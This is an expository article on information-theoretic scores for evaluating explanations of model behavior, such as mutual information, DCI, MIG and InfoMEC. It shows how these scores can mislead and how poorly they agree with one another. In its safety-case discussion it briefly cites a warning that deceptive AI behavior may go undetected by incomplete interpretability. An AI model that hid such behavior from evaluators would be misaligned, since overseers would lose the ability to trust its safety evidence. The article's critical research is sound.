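# What information-theoretic completeness scores certify about explanations of model behavior

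## What does it mean to score an explanation in bits?

An explanation of an AI model is any account people offer of what the model does, such as a list of the input words that mattered, a set of concepts, a diagram of the internal parts involved, or a paragraph of text. Neural networks learn their internal procedures from data, and their developers cannot read those procedures the way a programmer reads code. People therefore need explanations, and a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Looking over a few examples is unreliable. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation methods, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that people tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation. They found 362 publications that introduce or use numerical metrics for evaluating explanations, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups.

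Some of these metrics come from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. They treat an explanation as a message about the model's behavior and measure how much a reader learns from it in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Whether a high score is a sign that someone has understood the model depends on what the score measures, though people easily take it as one.

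### Inputs, behavior and explanations as variables

Let X be the input to a model f, for example a prompt. The behavior Y = f(X) is the model's output, or some property of the output, such as whether the model refused. E is the explanation. The evaluator chooses a test set, which determines how often each value of X occurs, and Y and E vary with X.

E therefore needs a value for every input. Some methods supply one directly. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) explains each of a model's decisions by selecting a fixed number of input features, which serve as E. A fixed text needs an extra step. The sentence "the model refuses requests about weapons" is the same for every prompt, and a constant carries no information about something that varies. Someone has to apply the sentence to each prompt and write down the prediction it implies, and that prediction is E.

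Writing Y = f(X) also assumes a deterministic model, one that always gives the same output for the same input. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. An evaluator can switch the randomness off or let Y stand for the probability of a refusal instead of a single reply.

### From entropy to a score between 0 and 1

Take a model that either refuses or answers, and a test set of 1,000 prompts of which it refuses 500. The entropy of Y is the average uncertainty about the behavior before anyone has seen an explanation:

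H(Y) = − Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible values of Y. When Y has two values, each with probability ½, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the model refused only 100 of the 1,000 prompts, the entropy would be 0.47 bits, because a guess that it will answer would be right 90% of the time. If the model never refused, the entropy would be 0.

Now let E be a flag that is on when the prompt mentions a weapon. Suppose the flag is on for 400 of the 500 refused prompts and for 100 of the 500 answered ones. The model then refuses 80% of the flagged prompts and 20% of the rest. The same formula, applied within either group, gives 0.72 bits. The average over the groups is the conditional entropy H(Y|E), the uncertainty that remains once a reader knows the explanation. Mutual information is the difference:

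I(E;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|E) = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits

Dividing I(E;Y) by H(Y) gives the normalized score, the share of the original uncertainty about Y that the explanation removes. The score runs from 0, when E and Y are independent, to 1, when E determines Y. Here H(Y) is 1 bit, so the normalized score is also 0.28. Normalizing lets us compare behaviors with different entropies, but the score is undefined for a behavior that never varies, because H(Y) is then 0.

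The score differs from percent correct. A reader who guesses from this flag is right 80% of the time, but the score is only 0.28. If the flag were right for 90% of the prompts in each group, the score would be 0.53, and at 99% it would be 0.92.

The same arithmetic applies to internal representations, the lists of numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT, an early language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. The part of speech of an English word in their test data had an entropy of 3.61 bits. Given BERT's representation of the word, 0.23 bits remained, for a normalized score of about 0.94. The variable being predicted was a factor, meaning a property of the data with known true values, rather than the model's behavior. The true probabilities are unknown, so the researchers had to estimate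 both entropies from samples, which introduces errors.

### Processing and recoding

Two properties of mutual information matter for everything built on it. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese et al., 2026) states both as standard theorems.

The data processing inequality holds that processing cannot add information. For any function g,

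I(g(E);Y) ≤ I(E;Y)

A reader who has E can compute g(E), so E tells them at least as much as g(E) does. Summarizing an explanation, rounding its numbers or merging its categories can therefore lower the score but not raise it. The inequality also applies to how E is produced. If a method computes E from the input without using the output, E cannot contain more information about Y than the input does.

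This gives a check on published numbers. In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) scored several sets of features by their mutual information with the predictions of a small decision tree. The original features scored 0.49, but they scored 0.51 after the researchers overwrote three randomly chosen features with a meaningless value. Overwriting features this way cannot raise the true mutual information, so the difference looks like estimation error.

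If g is reversible, meaning that E can always be recovered from g(E), the inequality holds in both directions and the two scores are equal. Reversible recoding therefore leaves mutual information unchanged. For example, a flag that is on whenever the model answers and off whenever it refuses scores the same as a flag with the opposite convention. An explanation translated from English into Finnish also keeps its score if the translation loses no information.

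Recoding can also scramble the parts of an explanation without changing its total score. Suppose E consists of two flags, one for "mentions a weapon" and one for "written in French". If we keep the weapon flag but replace the French flag with one that is on when exactly one of the two original flags is on, the score stays the same, because a reader can recover the French flag from the new pair. But the new flag doesn't correspond to anything a person would naturally name.

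*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses encryption as an extreme example. A text encrypted with RSA has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text does, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but to any actual reader it looks like noise. The paper proposes measuring usable information instead, defined as how much the best predictor in a chosen family gains from seeing E. The family consists of the predictors that the reader is able to run. By this measure decryption adds information, so the data processing inequality fails. The score also depends on the chosen family, so the same explanation may score well for one reader and near zero for another.

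The problem affects how networks are trained as well as how explanations are graded. Training on an information objective alone does not ensure that representations are simple to decode or robust to noise, and *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) attributes this to the same invariance. In one of its examples, a reader can get the class from one representation by checking whether a number exceeds ½, but needs a more elaborate rule for another.

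### The input as its own explanation

If someone offers the prompt itself as the explanation, then E = X. Because the model is deterministic, the prompt determines the behavior, so H(Y|X) = 0, I(X;Y) = H(Y), and the normalized score is a perfect 1. Yet the reader has learned nothing new and would still have to run the model to get from the prompt to the refusal.

A full printout of a language model's internal states would also score 1, because it would contain all the information in the prompt. Pimentel and colleagues proved that BERT's representations of a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does, on the mild assumption that no two sentences share a representation. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one, different prompts lead to different internal states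 in the kind of language model behind current chatbots. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same internal states, and their algorithm rebuilt prompts word for word from the internal states of GPT-2 Small.

A high score means little without a separate requirement that the explanation be short or readable. Chen and colleagues impose one by capping the number of selected features. *InfoCons* (2025), a method for explaining models that classify three-dimensional shapes, uses an older technique called the information bottleneck. It limits how much information the explanation may keep about the input, which rules out the trivial solution of using the input itself as the explanation. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez report I(X;E), the explanation's information about the input, alongside I(E;Y), its information about the model's predictions. Their decision tree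 identified the copyists of a twelfth-century Bible from ten measurements of the handwriting. Replacing the exact measurements with a few coarse ranges was worthwhile if one wants a simple explanation, because it reduced I(X;E) from 8.80 to 0.92 but I(E;Y) only from 0.49 to 0.41.

Compression also has a trivial solution. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, examine the case Y = f(X), where an explanation can copy the output, E = Y. The copy scores 1 and carries only H(Y) bits about the input. By the data processing inequality, no explanation with a perfect score can carry fewer. In the refusal example, the most compressed explanation with a perfect score is "it refused". The same problem affects partial scores, because an explanation that reveals the output on randomly chosen occasions and is otherwise blank gets the highest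 score possible at its level of compression. Excluding these cases requires a criterion other than information, usually a rule that E must consist of something like words from the prompt or concepts that a person can name.

Completeness also limits how short an explanation can be. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) define a task's complexity as the average length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input. They prove that the length of any single fixed description from which a reader could compute everything the model does, plus a measure of the model's prediction error, cannot fall noticeably below that complexity. So a model that performs well on a complex task has no short, complete description. Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for a readable explanation, and conclude that one should explain only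 the behavior that matters for the application. Choosing a narrow Y, such as refusal, is one way to do that.

### Four readings of a high score

Suppose now that an explanation is reasonably short, consists of things a person can name, and still scores close to 1. Someone might draw any of four claims from this, each stronger than the one before:

1. E predicts Y on the tested inputs.
2. Each part of E stands for one thing.
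3. E describes the computation that the model performs.
4. A dangerous behavior is absent from the model.

The sections that follow test them in turn.

Prediction is closest to what the formula measures, and it is a respectable goal. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs, and tests for this by comparing the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation. Even when prediction is the goal, the completeness score covers only the inputs in the test set, weighted by how often they occur there, and it assumes a reader who can use E.

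Drawing conclusions about the parts from the whole explanation is less secure, as the two scrambled flags show. Text labels have a related weakness. Researchers often extract thousands of features from a language model and have another model describe each one in words. Features are patterns of internal activity that seem to respond to particular topics. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) measures in bits how well these descriptions distinguish features. With 1,024 features and only 32 distinct descriptions, a reader gets at most 5 of the 10 bits needed to identify a feature. Every description may be accurate and still fit dozens of features.

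Some evaluators claim that these scores also reflect the model's computation. According to the online catalogue that accompanies the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, hosted by the German research center DFKI, high mutual information between explanation and output indicates that the explanation reflects and encompasses the model's relevant reasoning. The formula doesn't directly support this, because it contains E and Y but nothing about the steps between X and Y. The same explanation therefore gets the same score for two models that reach identical outputs by different routes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues note that researchers in the late 2010s catalogued a wealth of information present in language models' activations, but caution that deciding what to conclude from its presence still takes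 care.

A claim that a model lacks a dangerous behavior covers every input the model might meet, including those nobody has tried. It is the most important claim for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barez and colleagues warn that deceptive behavior may go undetected and that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

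## What do completeness, informativeness and the mutual information gap compute?

"Completeness" has at least three meanings in explanation research. For concept-based explanations, it means sufficiency, or how well a reader can recover the model's output from the concepts alone. For a network's internal representations, it means compactness, which is highest when each known property of the data is captured by a single component. For methods that divide the credit for an output among the input features, completeness is the axiom that the shares must add up to the output. Review articles use the word in other ways too. Dembinsky and colleagues list two reviews in which completeness and soundness together make up an explanation's fidelity, and two that treat "output-completeness" and "compactness" as separate properties.

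A sufficiency score compares the explanation E with the behavior Y, so it is evidence about whether E predicts Y. A compactness score compares parts of a representation with factors, so it is evidence about whether each part represents a single factor. Because its formula doesn't include Y, even a perfect compactness score doesn't show whether the model uses those parts to produce its output.

### Mutual information with the output

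The simplest sufficiency score is I(E;Y), the mutual information between explanation and output. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez use it to monitor fidelity. They read a low I(X;E), the mutual information between input and explanation, as a sign that an explanation applies broadly, because many inputs then share one description. *Learning to Explain* uses the same kind of quantity as an objective, looking for the input features that share the most information with the output.

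Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez report raw values, which are hard to compare across behaviors. For the decision tree that identified medieval copyists, the original measurements scored 0.49 and the coarse ranges 0.41. If we take 0.49 as H(Y), the coarse ranges keep about 84% of the information.

The score applies to the features used to write an explanation, not to what the explanation claims about them. The researchers ran LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the outputs around it. Overwriting three features barely changed the score. But for one sample that the tree assigned to copyist 7, the overwritten values included the distance between columns, which the tree uses to recognize that copyist, and LIME got wrong which features counted for and against the prediction. LIME came closer to the tree's true rules with the coarse ranges, even though their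 score was lower.

*Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) applies the same pair of scores to written explanations. The estimated information shared between an explanation and the input correlated with older measures of relevance. The information shared between an explanation and the target reflected more than the characteristics of the explanation's reasoning, so a high value does not by itself show that the reasoning is good.

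### Sufficiency as accuracy

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure sufficiency by accuracy instead of bits. They cut a network in two at an intermediate layer. A concept is a direction in the space of activations at that layer, and an input's concept scores record how strongly its activations point in each direction, with weak matches set to zero. The researchers then train a small network to turn the concept scores back into activations, feed the result into the second half of the original model, and count how often the model still gives the right label. The completeness score is

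(accuracy from the concepts − a) / (accuracy of the original model − a)

where a is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 1 means that the concepts support the same accuracy as the full activations.

The definition uses the best possible mapping from concepts to activations, but Yeh and colleagues trained one with 500 hidden units, so the score also depends on how well that training went. They passed its output through the model's own second half rather than a new network, partly to save computation and partly so that the score depends on the model under study.

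The main example uses XOR ("exclusive or"), which for two inputs is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a model depends on m concepts, each independently on or off with probability ½, and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are on. Someone who knows all m concepts can predict every output, so the score is 1. If one concept is missing, they can only guess at random, because that concept is equally likely to be on or off and determines the answer given the others. The score is then 0. The mutual information between the known concepts and the output is also 0 bits, so the drop to 0 doesn't come from using accuracy.

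Sufficiency is therefore a property of a set of concepts, and it need not increase gradually as the set grows. The older method TCAV ranks concepts individually by how much the output changes after a small step in each concept's direction, and Yeh and colleagues warn that ten highly ranked concepts may still be far from sufficient. Their own method, ConceptSHAP, credits single concepts by dividing the full set's score using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages each member's contribution over every order of joining. In the XOR example, each concept gets 1/m, although no concept is useful alone.

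In their completeness formula, Yeh and colleagues compare predictions with the correct labels in the dataset, not with the model's own outputs. Suppose the model and the version rebuilt from concepts are each right on 90% of inputs but err on different ones. The completeness score is 1, yet the two disagree on 20% of inputs. To measure what the model does, including its mistakes, an evaluator should replace the labels with the model's outputs.

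With that change we can compare accuracy and bits directly. The weapon flag from the refusal example let a reader predict 80% of the model's responses, compared with 50% by guessing. Its accuracy-based score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, while its share of the entropy was 0.28. The DFKI catalogue describes another sufficiency measure, which is how often inputs with the same explanation also have the same output, and the same flag scores 0.68 on it.

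High accuracy guarantees a minimum amount of information. By Fano's inequality, a reader who predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur, and is wrong 20% of the time, has at least 0.28 bits of information about the outcome. But more information doesn't always improve accuracy. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 1,000 prompts, and a flag is on for 200 prompts, 80 of them refused. The refusal rate is 40% when the flag is on and 2.5% when it is off, so knowing the flag removes 0.14 of the 0.47 bits of entropy, or about 30%. Because the model still answers most flagged prompts, the best guess is always that it will answer, and the reader is right 90% of the time with or without the flag.

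The same case shows why the baseline a must be chosen carefully. If a is the accuracy of a coin toss, a blank explanation scores (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. It scores 0 only if a is the accuracy of the best guess made without an explanation, which is 0.9 here.

### The DCI scores

The other family of scores began with learned representations. Such a representation is a list of numbers, and each number is a code. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three scores for how well codes line up with factors: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, or DCI. Modularity and compactness are clearer names for the first two. The procedure has four steps:

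1. Run the model on data whose K factors have known values, and record its L codes for each input.
2. For each factor, train a decoder, meaning a model that predicts the factor from all the codes together.
3. Read off how much each decoder relies on each code. This gives a table R, in which R_ij is the importance of code i for predicting factor j and each factor's importances add up to 1.
4. Compute the three scores from the table and the prediction errors.

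The modularity of code i is 1 minus the entropy of its importances across factors, after rescaling them to add up to 1:

D_i = 1 − H(R_i1, …, R_iK), rescaled, with logarithms to base K

A code that matters for one factor only gets 1, and a code that matters equally for all of them gets 0. The overall score is an average in which each code counts in proportion to its total importance, so unused codes drop out. Compactness reads the table the other way, asking for each factor how many codes its decoder needs:

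C_j = 1 − H(R_1j, …, R_Lj), with logarithms to base L

The overall score is the unweighted average over factors. Informativeness was originally the decoder's average prediction error, so lower values were better. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) redefined it as 1 minus the error.

Modularity and compactness use the entropy formula to measure how evenly a decoder relies on different codes, not to measure information about the data. A code that predicts one factor badly and the others not at all has a modularity of 1, so both scores need to be read alongside informativeness.

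All three scores also depend on the decoder. Eastwood and Williams tested four methods on computer-generated pictures of a teapot that varied in five factors: two viewing angles and three color values. With a linear decoder, the codes from InfoGAN, a generative network that produces images, had the lowest error, 0.23, compared with 0.37 for a variational autoencoder, another generative network. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, InfoGAN's error was 0.13 and the variational autoencoder's was lower, at 0.09. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses a third kind of decoder, gradient-boosted trees, so its DCI values aren't directly comparable with either set.

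DCI-ES scores this dependence separately as explicitness, which measures how simple a decoder can be and still do well. The researchers train decoders of increasing capacity, plot their losses, and compute the area between that curve and its lowest point. The score is 1 if the simplest decoder does as well as any. They also report size, the number of factors divided by the number of codes, because larger representations tend to score better. On images with seven factors, going from 5 codes to 500 raised informativeness from 0.75 to 1.0 and explicitness from 0.74 to 0.93. Someone who sees only those two scores might prefer the larger representation without knowing that it is 100 times as long.

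A low compactness score isn't always a fault either. One of the teapot's angles covers a full circle, and Eastwood and Williams point out that the networks they tested can't represent a circle accurately with a single code. Several codes instead resembled the angle's sine and cosine.

Readers also have to check which formula a paper uses for each score. The algorithm in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text* (2021) computes "disentanglement" as the entropy across codes for each factor and "completeness" as the entropy across factors for each code, which reverses the original definitions.

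### The mutual information gap

The mutual information gap, or MIG, needs no decoder. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, estimate the mutual information between every code and every factor. For each factor v_k they take the two codes that share most information with it, subtract the second value from the first, and divide by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over the K factors:

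MIG = (1/K) Σ [I(c_first; v_k) − I(c_second; v_k)] / H(v_k)

The mutual information gap runs from 0 to 1. Chen, Li and colleagues chose a gap rather than the highest value alone because the gap shrinks both when the representation mixes the factors, so that several codes carry some information about each, and when a second code repeats what the first already provides.

The mutual information gap (MIG) can be high even when one code captures several factors. Take two independent factors, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a representation in which one code has four values, one for each combination, while a second code never changes. The first code carries one bit of information about each factor and the second carries none, so the MIG is 1, even though the representation's modularity is 0. In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) accordingly class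 MIG as a measure of compactness alone.

When a network adds random noise to its codes, MIG can be computed on either the average value of each code or sampled values. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) computes both and reports a lower score for the sampled values because of the noise.

### Three sets of codes

The table compares three sets of codes for two independent factors, v1 and v2, each 0 or 1 with probability ½, to show what a single MIG value can hide. The DCI columns assume that a decoder spreads importance evenly over the codes it needs.

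| Codes | MIG | Modularity | Compactness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: v1, v2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: v1, v2, v2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| C: v1 XOR v2, v2 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 1 |

Set A is ideal. In set B, the gap is 1 for v1 but 0 for v2, because two codes are equally informative about v2. The average gap is 0.5. Each code is still informative about only one factor, so modularity stays at 1. The compactness of v2 falls to 1 − log₃ 2 = 0.37, and the average over v1 and v2 is 0.68.

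In set C, v2 has a gap of 1. Neither code alone carries any information about v1, since v1 XOR v2 is equally likely to match v1 or differ from it. The gap for v1 is therefore 0 − 0 = 0, and the MIG is again 0.5. A decoder for v1 needs both codes, so v1's compactness is 0 and the average compactness is 0.5. The XOR code matters only for v1, so its modularity is 1, but it carries a quarter of the total importance. The other code has importance ½ for v1 and 1 for v2, which gives it a modularity of 0.08. The weighted average modularity is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.08 = 0.31.

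Set B is harmless because deleting the duplicate leaves set A. Set C is the scrambled pair of flags from the previous section, with "written in French" as v1 and "mentions a weapon" as v2. Anyone inspecting its codes one at a time would conclude that the representation contains nothing about French. If the two properties were swapped, the same inspection would miss the information about weapons. That is a far worse fault in a safety case than a duplicate, but sets B and C have the same MIG.

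The DCI scores separate the two sets here only with a suitable decoder. Eastwood and Williams used the lasso, a linear decoder. In set B, it can put all its weight on either copy of v2 and fit equally well, which would raise compactness to 1. In set C, it finds no linear relation between v1 and the codes, so it yields no importances for v1.

### InfoMEC

Hsu and colleagues built their scores to keep these properties apart. InfoMEC stands for modularity, explicitness and compactness. It starts from the same table as MIG, the information each code has about each factor divided by the factor's entropy. For each code, InfoM takes the largest entry and divides it by the sum of that code's entries. It then averages over codes and rescales:

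InfoM = (average of largest entry / sum of entries − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

InfoC does the same for each factor across the L codes, with 1/L in place of 1/K. The ratio replaces the gap because a gap depends only on the two largest entries, so a third or fourth code could carry plenty of information without changing it.

Both scores are computed from pairs of one code and one factor. InfoE is instead the share of each factor's uncertainty that a linear decoder can remove using all the codes together, averaged over factors. It applies the concept of usable information, which Xu and colleagues introduced.

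On set B, InfoM and InfoE are 1 and InfoC is 0.63. On set C, InfoE drops to 0.5 because no linear decoder can undo the XOR. InfoM and InfoC are undefined because the XOR code has no information about either factor, which makes its ratio 0/0. With real data, small estimation errors would replace those zeros and the ratio could take almost any value, so an evaluator needs InfoE to notice the problem.

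Hsu and colleagues rank modularity first, explicitness second and compactness a distant third. They note that a representation with more active codes than factors can't be perfect in both modularity and compactness, as set B illustrates. On pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, their own network scored 0.95 for modularity and 0.55 for compactness. The β-TCVAE, which Chen, Li and colleagues had introduced together with MIG, scored 0.61 and 0.62. It ranks higher on compactness alone, although its codes mix factors much more.

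### Scores on a language model

Researchers now apply MIG to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It learns by reconstructing the activations from that list. Ideally each feature would stand for one concept, but nothing in ordinary training ties features to concepts people have names for. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds a second training stage that uses labels to reserve one feature, or slot, for each concept on a list.

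The AlignSAE paper tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, after training it on invented biographies of 1,000 people. The six concepts were the kinds of fact a question could ask for, such as a birth date or an employer. AlignSAE reached a MIG of 0.173, against 0.000 for a standard sparse autoencoder. In a harder task with 20 kinds of relationship between people, AlignSAE reached 0.035 and the standard autoencoder 0.004.

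Yang and colleagues describe the improvement as ranging from ninefold to infinite, but the infinite value comes from dividing by zero. A MIG of zero also doesn't show that the standard features carry no information about the concepts. Sets B and C illustrate two ways that features can carry information about a factor even when its gap is zero. Yang and colleagues' own explanation is that standard training spreads each concept over many features.

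The MIG of 0.173 is low. If the six concepts were equally common and each slot switched on only for its own concept, MIG would be about 0.93. (It would be below 1 because each question is about only one concept, so knowing that the employer slot is on also rules out birth date.) Yet at the seventh of GPT-2's 12 layers, the most active slot was the right one for every test question. Both results can hold because finding the most active slot involves comparing all six, while MIG is computed from each slot separately. The appendix with the MIG values also doesn't name a layer, so the two results may come from different activations. Yang and colleagues caution that the one-to-one match is a product of their training and not necessarily how GPT-2 organizes its knowledge, which matters for whether high-scoring explanations can misdescribe a model.

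They could compute MIG only because they had written the biographies and knew what each question was about. DCI, MIG and InfoMEC require the true value of every factor for every test input. I(E;Y) requires only explanations and model outputs, and the score from Yeh and colleagues requires task labels, or model outputs in their place. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that the strict definition of disentanglement often applies only to toy datasets with predefined factors.

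Nobody has a full list of the factors behind the prompts that a deployed chatbot receives, let alone their values. An evaluator can label a few, such as language or harmfulness, but the scores then cover only those. Chen, Li and colleagues similarly scored size, rotation and position in a standard set of pictures of simple shapes, and treated shape as noise. A code that recorded both horizontal position and shape could still have had the full mutual information gap for horizontal position. In the same way, a language-model feature could have perfect modularity for harmfulness and also respond to any number of unlabeled properties.

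## Do the scores agree with one another?

In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) review about a dozen scores for how well codes match factors. They observe that researchers often propose a new score together with a new training method, to show benefits that older scores don't capture. If the scores agreed, it would hardly matter which one a developer reported.

### Twelve thousand trained networks

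In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) compared six scores on more than 12,000 networks. They trained six variants of the variational autoencoder on seven sets of images. Each variant has a penalty meant to keep the factors apart, which they set to six different strengths. They repeated every combination with 50 random seeds. A seed fixes the random numbers used in training, so two networks that differ only in their seed share the same method, penalty strength and images.

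The six scores included MIG and DCI modularity. SAP is a gap like MIG, but it compares how accurately a simple predictor recovers a factor from each code. For the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, the evaluator holds one factor constant while the others vary, and counts how often a classifier identifies the constant factor from the codes. The sixth score, by Ridgeway and Mozer, uses mutual information to measure modularity.

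Locatello and colleagues then checked whether the scores ranked the networks in the same order. All the scores except Ridgeway and Mozer's correlated strongly with one another on dSprites, a set of simple white shapes, and on two of its variants. On the other four data sets, the correlations were only mild. Scores meant to measure the same property didn't always agree more closely than scores meant to measure different ones. MIG, which measures compactness, agreed closely with DCI modularity, but the Ridgeway–Mozer score, which is also supposed to measure modularity, agreed closely with neither.

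The random seed had a large effect on every score. On average, the training method explained 37% of the variance in scores, method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%. In many cases, a model with a bad setting and a lucky seed scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. The share of variance explained by method and penalty strength also depended on the score. On Cars3D, a set of car images, it was 69% for DCI modularity but only 4% for the BetaVAE score.

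One of their experiments resembles a developer tuning a model on one score and an outsider checking it with another. They picked the penalty strength that did best on a randomly chosen score and data set, then compared the resulting model, under a new seed, with a randomly selected one. The chosen setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time when the score and data set stayed the same, and 62.6% of the time with a different score on the same data set. When both changed, the figure was 54.9%, little better than chance.

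These were mostly synthetic images with a few independent factors, so the exact percentages may not carry over to language models. The extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, adds that the scores differ systematically in how they are estimated.

### Counterexamples with known answers

Nobody knows in advance how well a trained network's codes match the factors, so when two scores disagree, we can't tell which is wrong. Other researchers have therefore constructed representations of known quality and computed the scores for those.

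Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, required a score to be high for every representation that has the property it is meant to measure and low for every representation that lacks it. Of the five scores they examined, MIG met both requirements, while BetaVAE, FactorVAE, DCI modularity and SAP met neither.

Two of their counterexamples concern DCI modularity:

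- There are 11 factors and 11 codes. Each code has 80% of its importance on its own factor and 2% on each of the other ten. The score is 0.6, which they consider too low for codes that each mainly capture one factor.
- There are two factors and two codes. The first code captures one factor perfectly, and the second carries very little about either. The score is 0.957, although the representation has nearly lost a factor.

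The second case is the more serious, because a high value hides the loss.

The score in the first case is low because entropy rises sharply when importance is spread thinly over many factors. If the remaining 20% all went to one other factor, the score would be 0.79.

SAP relies on a linear predictor, so it can be too low for good codes and too high for bad ones. It was only 0.32 when each code was the fifteenth power of its own factor, even though the codes matched the factors one to one. It was 0.98 when a third code mixed high powers of both factors. The BetaVAE score was 0.9967 for three codes that each copied one of two factors at random, and the FactorVAE score was 1 for three codes that were all weighted sums of the same three factors.

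MIG qualifies as a measure of compactness, though the argument for this assumes exact values of mutual information. MIG can still be 1 when one code captures several factors, as the previous section showed.

In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) describe a case where they think MIG falls even though the representation improves. A network represents blue and yellow squares and circles with two codes. The first code predicts color and shape, each with 75% accuracy, and the second is noise. The MIG is 0.19. If the second code changes so that it predicts shape with 70% accuracy, the MIG falls to 0.13, because two codes now carry information about shape. Mahon and colleagues argue that this change is an improvement, because the first code now only has to lose its information about shape for each factor to have its own code. SAP also falls,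 from 0.25 to 0.15, as does the average of DCI modularity and compactness.

One could defend MIG here because shape has become less compact, but using MIG to track progress toward one code per factor is a problem. Mahon and colleagues' alternative, which assigns a different code to every factor and measures how accurately each code predicts its factor, rises from 0.25 to 0.45.

Their other objection is that most scores examine codes one at a time and miss information that only a combination reveals, as in the XOR example. They found signs that trained networks spread information across codes. In a network trained with the β-VAE method on Shapes3D, a set of pictures of simple three-dimensional objects, the single code assigned to a factor predicted it with 20% accuracy after adjusting for chance. A neural network that used all the codes reached 99.8%, and removing the assigned code lowered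 accuracy by only 8 percentage points. A linear decoder with all the codes reached 79%, so much of the spreading was probably simple mixing or duplication rather than anything like XOR.

### Three answers about the same copies

Carbonneau and colleagues first repeated the tuning problem on a smaller scale. They trained a β-VAE with 36 combinations of settings on each of two image sets and ranked the resulting models by each score. Even scores designed for the same property favored different models, and some rankings were inversely related.

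They then replaced the trained networks with formulas so they could change one property at a time. In one test, each factor was an angle represented by several codes, which were either exact copies of the angle or its sine and cosine. The table lists four scores meant to measure compactness, where 1 means a single code per factor.

| Score | Two copies | Four copies | Sine and cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
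| DCI compactness, lasso | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI compactness, random forest | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| SAP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| MIG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With four copies, the scores range from perfect to zero. DCI compactness is wrong when computed with the lasso, because the lasso ignores duplicates. When computed with the random forest, it falls as the number of copies grows. The two gap scores, MIG and SAP, are zero for both two and four copies.

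Carbonneau and colleagues also tested the scores on pure noise. With the lasso, DCI modularity and compactness were both above 0.3, because the decoder assigns uneven weights even when it predicts badly. They found the Ridgeway–Mozer score too high in most of their experiments, and concluded that it doesn't reliably measure modularity. That may be why it didn't agree with the other scores in the study by Locatello and colleagues.

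They recommend DCI with a random forest as the best all-round choice, though it is slow and needs careful tuning. Later tests found problems with DCI that their own tests did not cover.

### Four requirements for a score

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) also uses synthetic encoders. An encoder turns an input into codes, and the ones here are fixed formulas that copy the factors, mix them or ignore them. The encoders are not trained, so every failure is a fault in the score. Most tests use five factors and 1,000 examples.

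Their main text covers DCI modularity, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and R². MCC is the highest average correlation that can be obtained by pairing each factor with a different code. R² is the share of the factors' variance that a decoder can predict from all the codes, so it measures informativeness. MCC is especially common in research on recovering hidden factors. Of 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 that Joshi and colleagues reviewed, 25 used MCC, nine used R², two used DCI and none used MIG.

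They propose four requirements:

1. The score should not change when the factors become correlated, as long as the encoder stays the same.
2. It should be 1 if the codes preserve every factor that can vary independently, and lower if they lose one.
3. It should not change when an encoder uses more codes to represent the same factors equally well.
4. It should be close to 0 for random codes.

No score they tested meets all four. The table gives their verdicts.

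| Score | Correlated factors | Lost factors | Extra codes | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| R² | meets | partly | fails | meets |
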